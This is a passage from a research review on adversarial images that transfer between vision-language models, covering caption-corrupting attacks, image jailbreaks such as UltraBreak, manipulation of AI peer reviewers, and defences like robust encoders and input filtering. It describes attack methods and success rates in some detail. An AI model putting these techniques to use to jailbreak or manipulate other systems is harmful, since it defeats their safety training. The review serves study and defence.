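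The 14-billion-parameter InternVL3 model uses InternViT-300M as its image encoder, while the 78-billion-parameter model uses InternViT-6B. The surrogate encoder, taken from InternVL3-1B, is also an InternViT-300M, so it is closely related to the 14B model's encoder but not to the 78B model's.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-VL, 7B to 72B | InternVL3, 14B to 78B |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 56.9% to 57.1% | Down about 20 points, to 44.0% |
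| Feature optimal alignment | 57.5% to 61.7% | Down about 20 points, to 49.0% |
| M-Attack-v2 | 70.5% to 69.3% | Down about 16 points, to 64.8% |
| Multi-paradigm attack (Li and colleagues) | 69.7% to 71.4% | Down about 7 points, to 77.2% |
| Extended feature optimal alignment | 82.1% to 82.3% | Within 4 points, at 87.1% |

The larger InternVL3 model is much harder to fool with M-Attack than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen model is not. So a bigger language model doesn't seem to protect against the attack by itself, and the change of encoder is a natural explanation for the InternVL3 result. The Qwen comparison is a good control only if both sizes use the same kind of encoder, and Jia and colleagues don't say whether they do.

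Even if the encoder explains the drop in success, the cause may not be that the surrogates lack a relative of it. InternViT-6B is about 20 times as large as InternViT-300M and could be harder to fool whichever surrogates an attack uses. Results for AdvDiffVLM, an older attack that alters images with an image-generating model, support this possibility. It kept its original settings instead of using the five common surrogates, so it presumably did not use InternVL3-1B. Its success rate still fell by more than a third between the two InternVL3 models, to 19.4%, which is proportionally about the same drop as M-Attack's.

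InternViT-6B is also a partly related victim, because InternViT-300M learned to reproduce its outputs. Repeating the comparison without InternVL3-1B among the surrogates would be more informative. If the relationship between encoders matters, removing that surrogate should weaken the attack on the 14B model much more than on the 78B model.

In the last row of the table, the extended version of feature optimal alignment succeeds almost equally often on both InternVL3 models, which suggests that the relationship between the encoders has a limited effect on the strongest attacks. Success rates near 90% leave less room for a difference, but the 78B model is clearly less resistant to this attack than to M-Attack.

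The same attack succeeds on about 82% of images at both Qwen sizes, although no document examined here connects Qwen2.5-VL's encoder to any of the surrogates. Zhang and colleagues used a single CLIP surrogate at 8/255 and reached only 39.0% on the 7B model, even for the easier task of producing any wrong caption. The two studies score success differently, but an attacker who lacks the victim's encoder can evidently make up for much of that disadvantage with more surrogates, a larger perturbation budget and better optimization.

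## Experiments on images that aim to control a model's behaviour

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with requests it should refuse. When the input is an image, the attacker usually optimizes it end to end on a complete surrogate model. The image doesn't have to resemble anything, because the attacker wants to change what the model does, not how it describes the image. In the largest test so far, such images did not work on every model that contained the surrogate's encoder, which suggests that a shared encoder is not enough for transfer.

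### Same encoder, different language model

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 open models. Most belong to Prismatic, a suite that Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Prismatic VLMs* to compare design choices one at a time. The models combine a language model, such as Vicuna, Llama 2 or Mistral, with CLIP, SigLIP, or both SigLIP and DINOv2 as the image encoder. Schaeffer's team trained 18 more with newer language models. Two models in the collection can therefore share an encoder but have different language models, or the reverse.

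The comparison works only if models with the same encoder also have the same encoder weights. Karamcheti and colleagues kept the encoder frozen in their standard training because they found that training it further made the models significantly worse, especially at locating objects. Schaeffer and colleagues also describe training only the projector and the language model. Two Prismatic models with the same version of CLIP should therefore compute identical vectors from the same picture.

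Each attack started from random noise or a photograph and ran for 50,000 steps, apparently with no limit on how much the image could change. The loss rewarded harmful answers to a set of requests, and the tests used different ones. Claude 3 Opus rated how harmful and how useful each answer was, from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 100%. A score of 50% can mean that half the answers complied fully or that all of them complied halfway. The researchers also tried two automatic safety classifiers but dropped the results because the classifiers often disagreed with their reading of the answers.

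Every image worked on the model it was made on, typically within 500 steps. Images made on a single model transferred little or not at all to other models. A shared encoder made no visible difference, and neither did a shared language model or safety training. Schaeffer and colleagues then made images on three groups of eight models. Each image worked on all eight models in its group and on none outside it.

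Transfer was near zero in every case, so the experiment can't rule out that a matched encoder helps slightly, but it does show that a matched encoder isn't enough for an attack to transfer. Attacks on perception, however, can transfer. Images that Mei and colleagues made using only CLIP ruined the captions of both LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, even though the two models have different projectors and language models.

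Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that an image gives the attacker too much freedom, because the search has so many candidates that it can easily find one exploiting the quirks of one model, or of eight at once. The number of possible 512 by 512 pixel images has nearly two million digits, whereas the number of possible short text attacks has about 100 digits. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one, which supports this explanation.

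Overfitting to the surrogate also limits attacks on perception, and Nie and colleagues blame this on earlier methods' reliance on the encoder's final layer. Even a budget of 8/255 allows so many versions of one 336-by-336-pixel photograph that their number has more than 400,000 digits, yet attacks on perception still transfer fairly often within that budget. This freedom alone therefore can't explain why behavioural attacks do so much worse.

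### Transfer between near-copies

To find out when transfer does occur, the same team tested models that were more alike. They took four models with the same CLIP encoder, the same Vicuna language model and the same random starting values in the projector. One was trained on a standard dataset, and the other three on that dataset plus one or two more. In a separate test, they made an image using a model after one epoch (one pass over the training data) and tried it on later versions of the same model.

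| Victim model | Score without the attack | Score with the image |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on extra data | About 15% | 40–60% |
| Same model after three epochs | About 30% | About 40% |
| The attacked model itself | Not stated separately | About 87.5% |

If the attacked model also started at about 15%, between a third and three fifths of the effect transferred to the models with extra data. Transfer to later versions was strongest at 1.25 and 1.5 epochs, then weakened to about 10 points by three epochs. That remaining effect may be noise, since Schaeffer and colleagues saw success rates vary by about 10 points without any attack.

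In the most informative failure, an image made on one model did not transfer at all to another that differed only in how its training began. The first model used one-stage training, in which the projector and the language model learn together from the start. The second used two-stage training, in which the projector first learns alone from captioned pictures before both learn together. The encoder stays frozen throughout in both cases. Karamcheti and colleagues had found that one-stage models did slightly better on ordinary tests, so the extra stage adds little to what a model can do.

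Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the first stage in effect gives the projector a different starting point for joint training. Two projectors can evidently handle ordinary images equally well but respond differently to an adversarial one. The language models also diverge during joint training, so this comparison doesn't show that the projector alone causes the difference.

Images transferred well when the attacker had many near-copies of the victim. The researchers took nine closely related models, chose one as the victim and made an image using the other eight. The victim's compliance score was then almost the maximum. Images made using two near-copies worked less well, and images made using only one worked worse still. The exception was the two-stage model, which resisted even the image made using all eight others.

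An attacker is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a private commercial model. The risk is more realistic for a company that lightly fine-tunes an open model, because an attacker can download the same model and make similar variants. In that case, the attacker needs a similar version of the whole system, including the projector and language model.

### After the projector

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues looked for where in a model the attack fails. They ran 100 small CIFAR-10 photographs through several models and compared the vectors at the encoder's output, after the projector and in the language model's last layer. After the projector, no two models had similar vectors by cosine similarity. By the last layer, the vectors of models built on the same language model were very similar again.

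Some groups of models still scored high on CKA, which ignores rotations, even after the projector, so their projectors may arrange pictures in much the same way but in different coordinates. The scores could also be inflated, because the formula that Gupta and colleagues print for CKA omits the usual centring step. Unless they centred the vectors beforehand, any large component that all the pictures share would push the score towards 1.

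They then bypassed the encoder and projector by optimizing changes to the vectors that enter the language model, rather than to pixels. These attacks did transfer to other models. They give no success rates in the text, so the experiment is better evidence of where the obstacle to transfer lies than of how large it is.

The attack transferred at the point where the models' vectors differed, which seems to conflict with the rotation theorem, by which an internal change should rarely transfer between models with unrelated coordinates. A likely explanation is that the attack delivers the same vectors to each language model, and language models with a common ancestor may well respond to those vectors in the same way. The vectors differed in the comparison because each projector sends the same photograph to a different place. An attacker who can only submit an image therefore cannot deliver the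 same vectors to each language model.

If so, transfer should be strongest between models built on the same language model. Gupta and colleagues saw signs of this when they optimized a string of text on two Prismatic models at a time and tested it on 14 others. The success rate ranged from 0 to 100% across the victim models and tended to be higher when the language models came from the same family. Sharing an encoder seemed to make no difference, which is unsurprising because the models received no image in this test.

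Many Prismatic models comply when the attack is given as text, so being unusually good at refusing doesn't explain why they resist the image attacks.

### Models that turn pictures into tokens

If projectors are the obstacle, models without them might be easier to attack. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on Chameleon, a family of Meta models that have no CLIP-style encoder or conventional projector. Chameleon converts a picture into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the language model processes them together with the text tokens. This conversion blocks gradients, so the researchers made their images using two smooth approximations of it.

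The table gives the share of 80 test requests that produced an unsafe answer. The attacker made each image or text using Chameleon-7B and 10 other requests.

| Attack | Chameleon-7B | Chameleon-30B | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Image, first approximation | 72.5% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Image, second approximation | 53.8% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Text | 50.0% | 6.3% | 41.3% |

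The images had no effect on the larger Chameleon and made only one more request succeed on LLaVA-1.6. On the original model, the text attack was weaker than the best image, but it transferred far better.

However, the first image row overstates the contrast. In a related test with images tailored to single requests, images made with the first approximation succeeded 70.0% of the time when the model kept that approximation, but 0.0% when the same model used its normal conversion. An image that fails on the unmodified surrogate has little chance of working on another model. The second approximation is a fairer test because its images still had a 47.5% success rate with the normal conversion, but they didn't transfer either.

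Chameleon-30B is also hard to attack. It refused 98.8% of the requests without an attack, and even the text attack gained only 6.3 points. Rando and colleagues note that Chameleon models often refuse harmless requests too. The failure on LLaVA-1.6 is therefore better evidence, although LLaVA processes images in an entirely different way. The results show that removing the projector doesn't by itself make jailbreak images transfer, but they can't show how much a shared image tokenizer would help between two models that refuse less.

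### Reports of successful transfer

Several studies report that behavioural attacks do transfer between models. Some of the disagreement comes from how studies score success. Zhenxing Niu and colleagues reported in 2024 that images made on versions of MiniGPT-4 worked on four other models. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the study counted any answer that didn't open with a standard refusal, so nonsense could count as success. The study also didn't report success rates without an attack. Its success rate on LLaVA, about 25%, is close to what Schaeffer's team measured on similar models without one. When they gave LLaVA the request from the study's main example without an image, the answer was almost the same.

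Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, made images using three models and tested them on a fourth. They report a clear transfer trend only for LLaVA-1.5, which gave unsafe answers to 18.5% of requests without an attack, compared with 1.9% to 3.4% for the other three models. A simple text attack without any image raised LLaVA's rate to 45.3%. The image attack may well have transferred, but the result is harder to interpret because LLaVA was already the most likely to give unsafe answers.

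Other studies succeeded at easier tasks, and Gupta and colleagues list three ways those studies differed from their own. Some used images with meaningful content, such as readable text. Others, including one by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, tried to make the model produce toxic language in general rather than comply with the user's request. A third group made each image to produce one chosen output rather than to work with any request. Gupta and colleagues place a 2025 study by Kai Hu and colleagues in this group, along with Yunqing Zhao and colleagues' text-matching attack. Hu's positive results don't contradict the Prismatic experiments, because the two studies tested different goals. Gupta and colleagues leave open which difference matters most.

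*Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) altered figures in scientific papers so that multimodal models acting as peer reviewers would give higher scores. Images made on one 7-billion-parameter model with projected gradient descent raised scores from other models of that size by 9.8 to 12.5 points on average, and scores from models with 24 to 32 billion parameters by 7.4 to 8.9 points. The paper attributes this to visual features that the models share. The goal is also easier than a jailbreak because the model carries out the task it was given, so the image only has to make the work look better and doesn't have to overcome a refusal. Harmful manipulation is therefore possible even when jailbreaks transfer poorly.

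### An image jailbreak that does transfer

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, by Cui, Li and colleagues (2026; a different team from Xuanming Cui's), reports the result that is hardest to explain away. Their attack, UltraBreak, uses one model, Qwen2-VL-7B, to make a single image that works with many requests, so its goal is close to that of Schaeffer and colleagues.

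On SafeBench, a collection of harmful requests, UltraBreak had an average success rate of 71.1% on five unseen open models, but the rate without the attack was already 40.6%. On AdvBench, whose requests the models refuse more reliably, the averages were 52.2% with the attack and 6.0% without it.

UltraBreak also appears to change the wording of the request. A test without the image shows how much the wording achieves alone. These are the results on AdvBench:

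| Model | No attack | Text part only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B (surrogate) | 0.4% | 10.2% | 72.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the model with the highest success rate, the image added almost nothing to that rate. On the other three victim models, it added 28 to 62 points. The average gain across all four was about 32 points, roughly half the gain on the surrogate. The attack therefore transferred substantially, including to GLM, which comes from a different developer and model family.

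A second measure, which rates from 0 to 1 how specific and convincing the harmful answers are, rose from 0.02 to 0.27 on Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.02 to 0.19 on GLM. These increases are smaller than the gains in success rate but still clear, so looser scoring can't explain those gains.

The method is the more likely reason. Cui and colleagues vary the position, angle and size of the image during optimization, penalize abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and reward answers with the right meaning instead of one exact wording. When they removed the constraints on the image, AdvBench success was still 63.3% on the surrogate but fell to 2.3% on Qwen2.5-VL and 9.4% on GLM. An older end-to-end attack without these measures reached 97.8% on the surrogate with SafeBench requests but averaged 20.0% on the other models, below the floor. This repeats the earlier failures with different models and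 suggests that the attack methods were partly responsible for them. Schaeffer and colleagues said that they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and that tighter constraints on the image might make it transfer.

The constraints also produced shapes resembling letters in a pattern that otherwise had no visible structure. Cui and colleagues argue that such shapes transfer between models because many kinds of model learn to read text in pictures. If so, the attack changes behaviour partly by changing what the model recognises in the image.

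### Why false content transfers more easily than compliance

Two models can agree about every photograph and still respond differently to a jailbreak image. Suppose they share an encoder that outputs two numbers, which are always equal for ordinary photographs. One model's projector passes on the first number and the other's passes on the second. Both projectors give the same result on every photograph, so the difference never shows up in training. A jailbreak image can make the two numbers unequal, and the projectors then pass on different values.

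An attack on perception might change the encoder's output for a picture of a harbour from (2, 2) to (8, 8), the output for a bowl. Both projectors pass on 8, and both models answer "bowl". Suppose that the language model stops refusing when it receives a number above 20, which no photograph produces. An attacker working on the first model finds an image with the output (30, 2). The first projector passes on 30, and the attack succeeds. The second projector passes on 2, so the second model responds as it would to an ordinary picture of a harbour.

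Images that make a model perceive false content transfer between models because training makes projectors handle vectors typical of photographs in similar ways, but not other vectors. A targeted attack on perception must bring the image close to one particular embedding, which has a meaning in every model with that encoder, whereas an end-to-end jailbreak can use any vectors that make the surrogate comply. Most of those vectors may work for reasons peculiar to that surrogate.

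This account fits the failure of attacks to transfer between one-stage and two-stage models, whose projectors started training from different points. It also fits the success of attacks that bypass the projector. It explains why near-copies of a model are vulnerable, since their projectors should still map unusual vectors to similar outputs. UltraBreak fits the account if its letter-like shapes carry content that different models recognize.

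Safety training is a competing explanation for the poor transfer. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so an attack that aims to control behaviour meets more resistance than one that makes a model say "bowl". This probably matters for a model like Chameleon-30B, but it explains less of the Prismatic results, where attacks transferred just as poorly between models without safety training.

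The two kinds of attack differ in method as well as in goal. Many perception attacks use crops, several surrogates and a perturbation budget, while Schaeffer and colleagues used unconstrained images and a plain end-to-end loss. A more controlled test would make both kinds of image on the same Prismatic model, with the same budget and random transformations, then try them on models that share its encoder but not its projector. If the explanation is right, the false content should transfer to those models, but the compliance mostly should not.

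## Experiments that replace or harden the encoder

If an attack works because the victim model's encoder reacts to an altered image as the surrogate did, changing only the encoder should protect the model. Researchers have tested this mainly to find a defence. They retrain the encoder so that small pixel changes affect its output less, put it back into the same multimodal model and repeat the attack. Using images made on the old encoder shows how much the attack depended on that encoder. To measure how much protection remains once the attacker adapts, the images have to be made on the new one.

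### Retraining CLIP to keep its own embeddings

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced a retraining method called FARE. It starts from CLIP's weights and keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ₀, as a reference. The loss for an image *x* is

*L*(*x*) = max over *z* of ‖φ(*z*) − φ₀(*x*)‖², with |*z*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value *i*

where φ is the encoder in training. Each training step has two parts. Projected gradient descent first searches for the altered image *z* whose embedding is furthest from the original embedding of *x*. The program then adjusts the weights of φ to bring that embedding back. The method needs no labels or captions, so any collection of images will do.

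The three-pixel toy encoder shows how this can work. It gives the picture (10, 4, 3) the embedding (6, 10), and an attacker who can change each pixel by two levels can move that embedding by a squared distance of at most 4² + 6² = 52. Suppose again that in every ordinary picture the first pixel is twice the second plus 2. The first output, *x*₁ − *x*₂, then equals *x*₁/2 + 1 for all these pictures. Changing the encoder to compute *x*₁/2 + 1 leaves their embeddings unchanged, but the attacker can now move the first output by at most 1 instead of 4. The worst squared distance falls to 1² + 6² = 37.

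The projector and language model have learned to use CLIP's vectors for ordinary photographs. If the new encoder produces nearly the same vectors for those photographs, it can replace CLIP in LLaVA or OpenFlamingo without retraining the other parts. Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that if the new embedding of an image *x* lies within a distance *d* of the original embedding φ₀(*x*), its cosine similarity to any caption changes by at most 2*d*/‖φ₀(*x*)‖. Keeping *d* small therefore preserves CLIP's ability to match images with text.

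TeCoA, an earlier method by Chengzhi Mao and colleagues, lacks this property. It trains CLIP to classify altered images from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, by comparing them with the names of the classes. That can distort the embeddings of anything outside those classes. Its loss also ignores the length of each embedding, whereas multimodal models use embeddings at full length. In a test on 500 images, TeCoA moved the embeddings of unaltered pictures by an average squared distance of 293, compared with 48 for FARE. An attack with a budget of 4/255 moved the original CLIP's embeddings by 904, but left FARE's 82 from the original.

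FARE's loss uses only the vector that summarizes the whole image, although LLaVA receives the patch vectors. Including the patch vectors in the loss took more memory and brought no improvement. The protection probably extends to the patch vectors because the same layers compute both kinds of vector.

The retraining took two passes over ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) later reintroduced language by guiding the retraining with higher-quality text, and reports better robustness in classification.

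### The same images with a different encoder

Schlarmann and colleagues optimized adversarial images end to end against LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo with the original CLIP encoder, then tested them on the same models with retrained encoders. They also made new adversarial images for each retrained encoder. The table gives LLaVA-1.5's caption scores on COCO with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The fraction after each method's name is the budget used in retraining.

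| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | Unaltered images | Made on LLaVA with original CLIP | Made on OpenFlamingo with original CLIP | Made on LLaVA with the encoder in this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 25.5 | 3.1 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 115.5 | 115.9 | 31.0 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 105.3 | 108.8 | 40.9 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 95.7 | 93.5 | 35.3 |

With the original CLIP, attack images made on OpenFlamingo ruined most of LLaVA's captions, and those made on LLaVA cut OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3. The attacks used the complete models, but the images also worked against a model with a different projector and language model. With a retrained encoder, the same images had no measurable effect. Some scores were slightly higher than those for unaltered images, because the attacks used 500 sampled images and the unaltered scores came from the full dataset.

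Only the encoder changed between these tests, so the damage must depend on how that encoder responds to the altered pixels. This is direct causal evidence, but it does not show that a shared origin is enough for an attack to transfer. FARE's encoder is fine-tuned from CLIP, and a victim model that contains it would count as reusing an encoder. Yet after two passes of training, images made to attack the original CLIP encoder no longer worked, even though the two encoders still produce nearly the same outputs for ordinary photographs.

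The test also changes two things at once. The new encoder no longer matches the surrogate, and it is harder to fool whichever surrogate the attacker uses. The last column of the table helps to separate the two. Replacing CLIP with the 4/255 version of FARE raised LLaVA's score on the original adversarial images from 3.1 to 105.3. When the attacker made new images for FARE, the score fell back to 40.9. About 63% of the protection therefore disappeared once the attacker had the right encoder:

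(105.3 − 40.9) / (105.3 − 3.1) = 0.63

The same calculation gives 75% for the 2/255 version in LLaVA, and 72% and 78% for the 4/255 and 2/255 versions in OpenFlamingo, so most of the apparent robustness came from the mismatch. These figures probably overstate how much an ordinary mismatch would weaken an attack, because FARE's training specifically removes the weaknesses that images made on CLIP exploit.

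A cleaner experiment would replace CLIP with another ordinary encoder. *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) compared models that would suit this experiment. All used the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna language model, but their encoders were CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 or an ImageNet classifier. Attacks made on each model with a budget of 8/255 cut its COCO caption score from more than 100 to between 2.1 and 7.3. An ordinary replacement encoder therefore gives almost no protection against an attacker who has access to it. Testing each model's attack images on the other three models would show how much protection comes from encoder mismatch alone.

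### Attacks fitted to the robust encoder

Robust encoders did better when the attacker wanted an exact sentence. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output six chosen texts, including false financial advice and a link to a website, using 25 photographs for each. They optimized each image against the encoder under test for 10,000 steps. All 150 attempts succeeded against the original CLIP at perturbation budgets of both 2/255 and 4/255, while none succeeded against the 4/255 version of FARE. The 2/255 version stopped every attack at 2/255, but 2.0% succeeded at 4/255.

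An attack may fail simply because it is too weak. Even against the original CLIP, success fell from 100% to 59.3% when the researchers ran only 500 steps at 2/255. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) reports that targeted attacks on a model with FARE largely succeeded again at 8/255, twice the budget used in its training.

Schlarmann and colleagues also tested jailbreak images, again made separately for each encoder. Without an attack, LLaVA gave harmful answers to 12 of 40 requests with CLIP and 13 with FARE. At a budget of 64/255, large enough to make the changes obvious, the totals rose to 36 and 23. A robust encoder therefore limits attacks on behaviour too, presumably because the attacker cannot push its output as far from that of ordinary photographs. The sample is small, and the researchers warn that stronger jailbreak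 methods might show that the encoder protects less than these results suggest.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Across two captioning and two question-answering datasets, LLaVA's average score on unaltered images fell from 76.2 with CLIP to 71.1 with the 2/255 version of FARE and 65.0 with the 4/255 version. Accuracy fell most, proportionally, on questions about text in images, from 37.1% to 31.9% and 27.6%, so the model lost about a quarter of its correct answers with the 4/255 version. Reading small letters depends on fine detail, and an encoder trained to ignore small pixel changes may well lose some of it.

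The loss of accuracy also varies by subject. When the encoders were used alone as classifiers, CLIP averaged 73.1% on 13 datasets and the 4/255 version of FARE averaged 61.1%. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures, accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3%. LLaVA also made more mistakes about which objects a picture contained, and its score on a test of such mistakes fell from 84.5 to 76.3. A developer who adopted this encoder would accept more errors in ordinary use in exchange for protection against an attack that most users may never face.

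### Robust training on a larger scale

Malik and colleagues argue that FARE can't become much more robust because it has to stay close to CLIP's original embeddings. They tested encoders without this restriction. The most useful, AdvXLCLIP-L, comes from earlier work that used CLIP's method on a very large set of captioned web images, with adversarial changes throughout training. It has the same ViT-L/14 architecture as CLIP but produces different embeddings, so LLaVA needs a newly trained projector and a language model tuned to match.

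They attacked each model first with a single method and then with an ensemble that tries several correct answers as targets and spends more computation on the images that resist. They fitted every attack to the model under test at 8/255. The table shows averages over two captioning and four question-answering datasets. Sim-CLIP is another method that retrains CLIP while keeping its embeddings close to the originals.

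| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, unaltered | Captions, single attack | Captions, ensemble | Answers, unaltered | Answers, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 30.3 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

The older robust encoders offer limited protection against the stronger attack. FARE keeps 45% of its ordinary caption score under the single attack but only 15% under the ensemble. AdvXLCLIP-L keeps 43% even under the ensemble, and its score on unaltered images is much closer to CLIP's. Some robustness can therefore remain when the attack is fitted to the new encoder, but the model still loses more than half of its captioning performance.

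Malik and colleagues also compared FARE with AdPO, a 2025 method that trains the encoder to prefer correct answers on clean images over wrong answers on altered ones. AdPO outperformed FARE on both clean and attacked images, but the ensemble still overcame most of its protection.

They attribute AdvXLCLIP-L's advantage to adversarial training on images paired with text. For comparison, they tested a robust encoder trained only on ImageNet, which reached 7.3 on captions under the ensemble. That encoder is also smaller, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of text. Two larger relatives of AdvXLCLIP-L, which had further adversarial training on ImageNet labels, provide better evidence. They scored 32.9 and 34.4, below the 41.6 of AdvXLCLIP-L, which didn't have this extra training.

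To test whether the other parts of a model can learn to cope with a fragile encoder, the researchers left CLIP unchanged and trained LLaVA's projector and language model on adversarial images. The average caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 on unaltered images, and the ensemble attack still reduced the score to zero. This fits the idea that later components can't restore distinctions the encoder has lost.

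The same training did help a model that already had AdvXLCLIP-L. Under the ensemble attack, its caption score rose from 41.6 to 43.5 and its correct answers from 25.9% to 30.2%, though performance on unaltered images dropped slightly. When the researchers also trained the encoder during this stage, the caption score under attack fell to 35.1. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from the encoder, and training the encoder further can weaken that protection.

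### Robust encoders as surrogates

A robust encoder protects the model that contains it, but it also gives attackers a better surrogate. Mei and colleagues used their untargeted attack on patch vectors to make adversarial images on the original CLIP, FARE and TeCoA, then compared the results. The table shows COCO caption scores, so lower numbers mean more damage. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for the two LLaVA columns and 16/255 for the other three.

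| Images made on | LLaVA-1.5 with CLIP | LLaVA-1.5 with FARE | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 115.5 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 100.4 | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.1 | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |

Images made on FARE reduced the scores of MiniGPT-4, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL by 91%, 33% and 27%, far more than images made on CLIP did. The surrogate that matches the target's encoder is not always the best one. The original CLIP was the best surrogate for LLaVA with CLIP, but images made on TeCoA did more damage to LLaVA with FARE than images made on FARE itself. OpenFlamingo showed the same pattern, with a score of 22.6 for TeCoA images and 36.4 for FARE images.

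Mei and colleagues tracked how far the patch vectors moved during an attack. Images made by attacking FARE greatly changed CLIP's vectors from early on, whereas images made by attacking CLIP hardly changed FARE's. They think this is because a robust encoder ignores the small, fragile patterns that are enough to fool CLIP. An attack on it has to find changes with a broader effect, and these also disturb other encoders.

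Of the three explanations of transfer, this result favours features that encoders learn in common. Encoder reuse can't explain why images made with FARE transfer so much better than those made with CLIP, because FARE descends from CLIP and is no more closely related to the encoders of the last three models. Real traces of a target can't explain it either, since the attacks were untargeted. But for LLaVA with the original CLIP, attacking through the same encoder still made a large difference, reducing the score to 3.7 instead of 22.1 or 38.7. Encoder reuse and shared features can evidently both matter, depending on the victim.

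With a budget of 16/255, the images made on robust encoders may hide some of a picture's real content, which would make it harder for people to describe too. The size of the changes is not the whole reason these images are stronger, because the images made on CLIP used the same budget and did much less harm. Asking people to caption both sets would show whether the changes made on robust encoders hide content or exploit patterns that affect only networks.

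Developers who harden an encoder to protect their own models must decide whether to publish it. If they publish the weights, as happened with FARE, other developers can use the encoder as a defence, but attackers can also use it against models that still contain ordinary encoders.

### Models with two encoders

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested whether a second encoder protects a model by giving the language model another view of the picture if one encoder fails. They used models that combine DINOv2 with CLIP or SigLIP, and gave the altered image only to DINOv2 and the original to the other encoder. The attacks used gradients through the complete model, with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

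With DINOv2 and CLIP, the COCO caption score fell from 113.8 to 6.0, even though CLIP still received a clean photograph. With DINOv2 and SigLIP, it fell from 125.9 to 25.2. A one-step attack was much weaker, leaving scores of 100.8 and 109.8, so the clean view helped until the attacker used more steps.

SigLIP's clean view gave more protection than CLIP's, but the two models also had different starting scores and image resolutions, so the reason is unclear. Neither language model had learned to recognize when its two views disagreed. One possible explanation is that a strong attack makes DINOv2 produce vectors unlike those of any photograph, and these vectors then dominate the answer.

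This white-box experiment does not show that images made on DINOv2 alone would transfer to such models. A real attacker also can't send different pictures to the two encoders, since both receive whatever the user submits. The result still suggests that if a private model contained several encoders and only one were public, the public one might be enough for an attack, even if the others were hardened.

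### Cleaning the image before the encoder

A service can also process an image before the encoder receives it. Malik and colleagues added random noise to the images given to LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder. Under attack, this raised caption scores and question accuracy from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders. It had little effect on scores for images that were not attacked. The defence still helped when the attacker averaged gradients over noisy copies of the image, but not when the attacker knew everything about the defence.

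Noise seems to help because it partly breaks the adversarial pattern, which depends on precise pixel values. After an attack, the encoder's vectors for an image had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to those of the clean original, and strong noise raised this to 0.71. With a robust encoder, the similarity was already about 0.95 and noise hardly changed it.

Images designed for transfer are harder to clean. Jia and colleagues applied six defences to targeted images before sending them to commercial models. JPEG compression used a quality setting of 75, and bit-depth reduction rounded each colour to 16 levels. Total-variation minimization smoothed small variations, and the median filter replaced each pixel with the middle value of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood. ComDefend and DISCO are networks trained to remove adversarial changes. The table gives average attack success on six models, with 100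 image pairs for each.

| Defence | M-Attack-v2 | Multi-paradigm attack (Li and colleagues) | Extended feature optimal alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression | 55.7% | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 50.8% | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| Total-variation minimization | 49.5% | 56.7% | 73.7% |
| ComDefend | 37.0% | 39.3% | 61.8% |
| Median filter | 34.3% | 38.2% | 60.5% |
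| DISCO | 29.7% | 38.2% | 58.7% |

DISCO reduced the success of the strongest attack by about a third, from 85.5% to 58.7%, and that of M-Attack-v2 by more than half. The median filter, a simple rule, did almost as well. The strongest attack also still worked after pixel values were rounded to 16 levels, which are about 17 brightness steps apart, slightly more than the attack's budget of 16. Its changes must therefore include patterns large or consistent enough to remain after rounding removes the exact pixel values. These patterns could be real traces of the target or features that many encoders share.

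The comparison doesn't report how the defences affected the models' descriptions of ordinary images. A median filter can erase small print, so it may worsen those descriptions much as a robust encoder does. The comparison also didn't test attacks adapted to the defences. An attacker who expected a median filter could include it in every optimization step, as existing attacks do with crops and changes in brightness, and would probably recover some of the lost success.

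## Tests on commercial systems whose encoders are undisclosed

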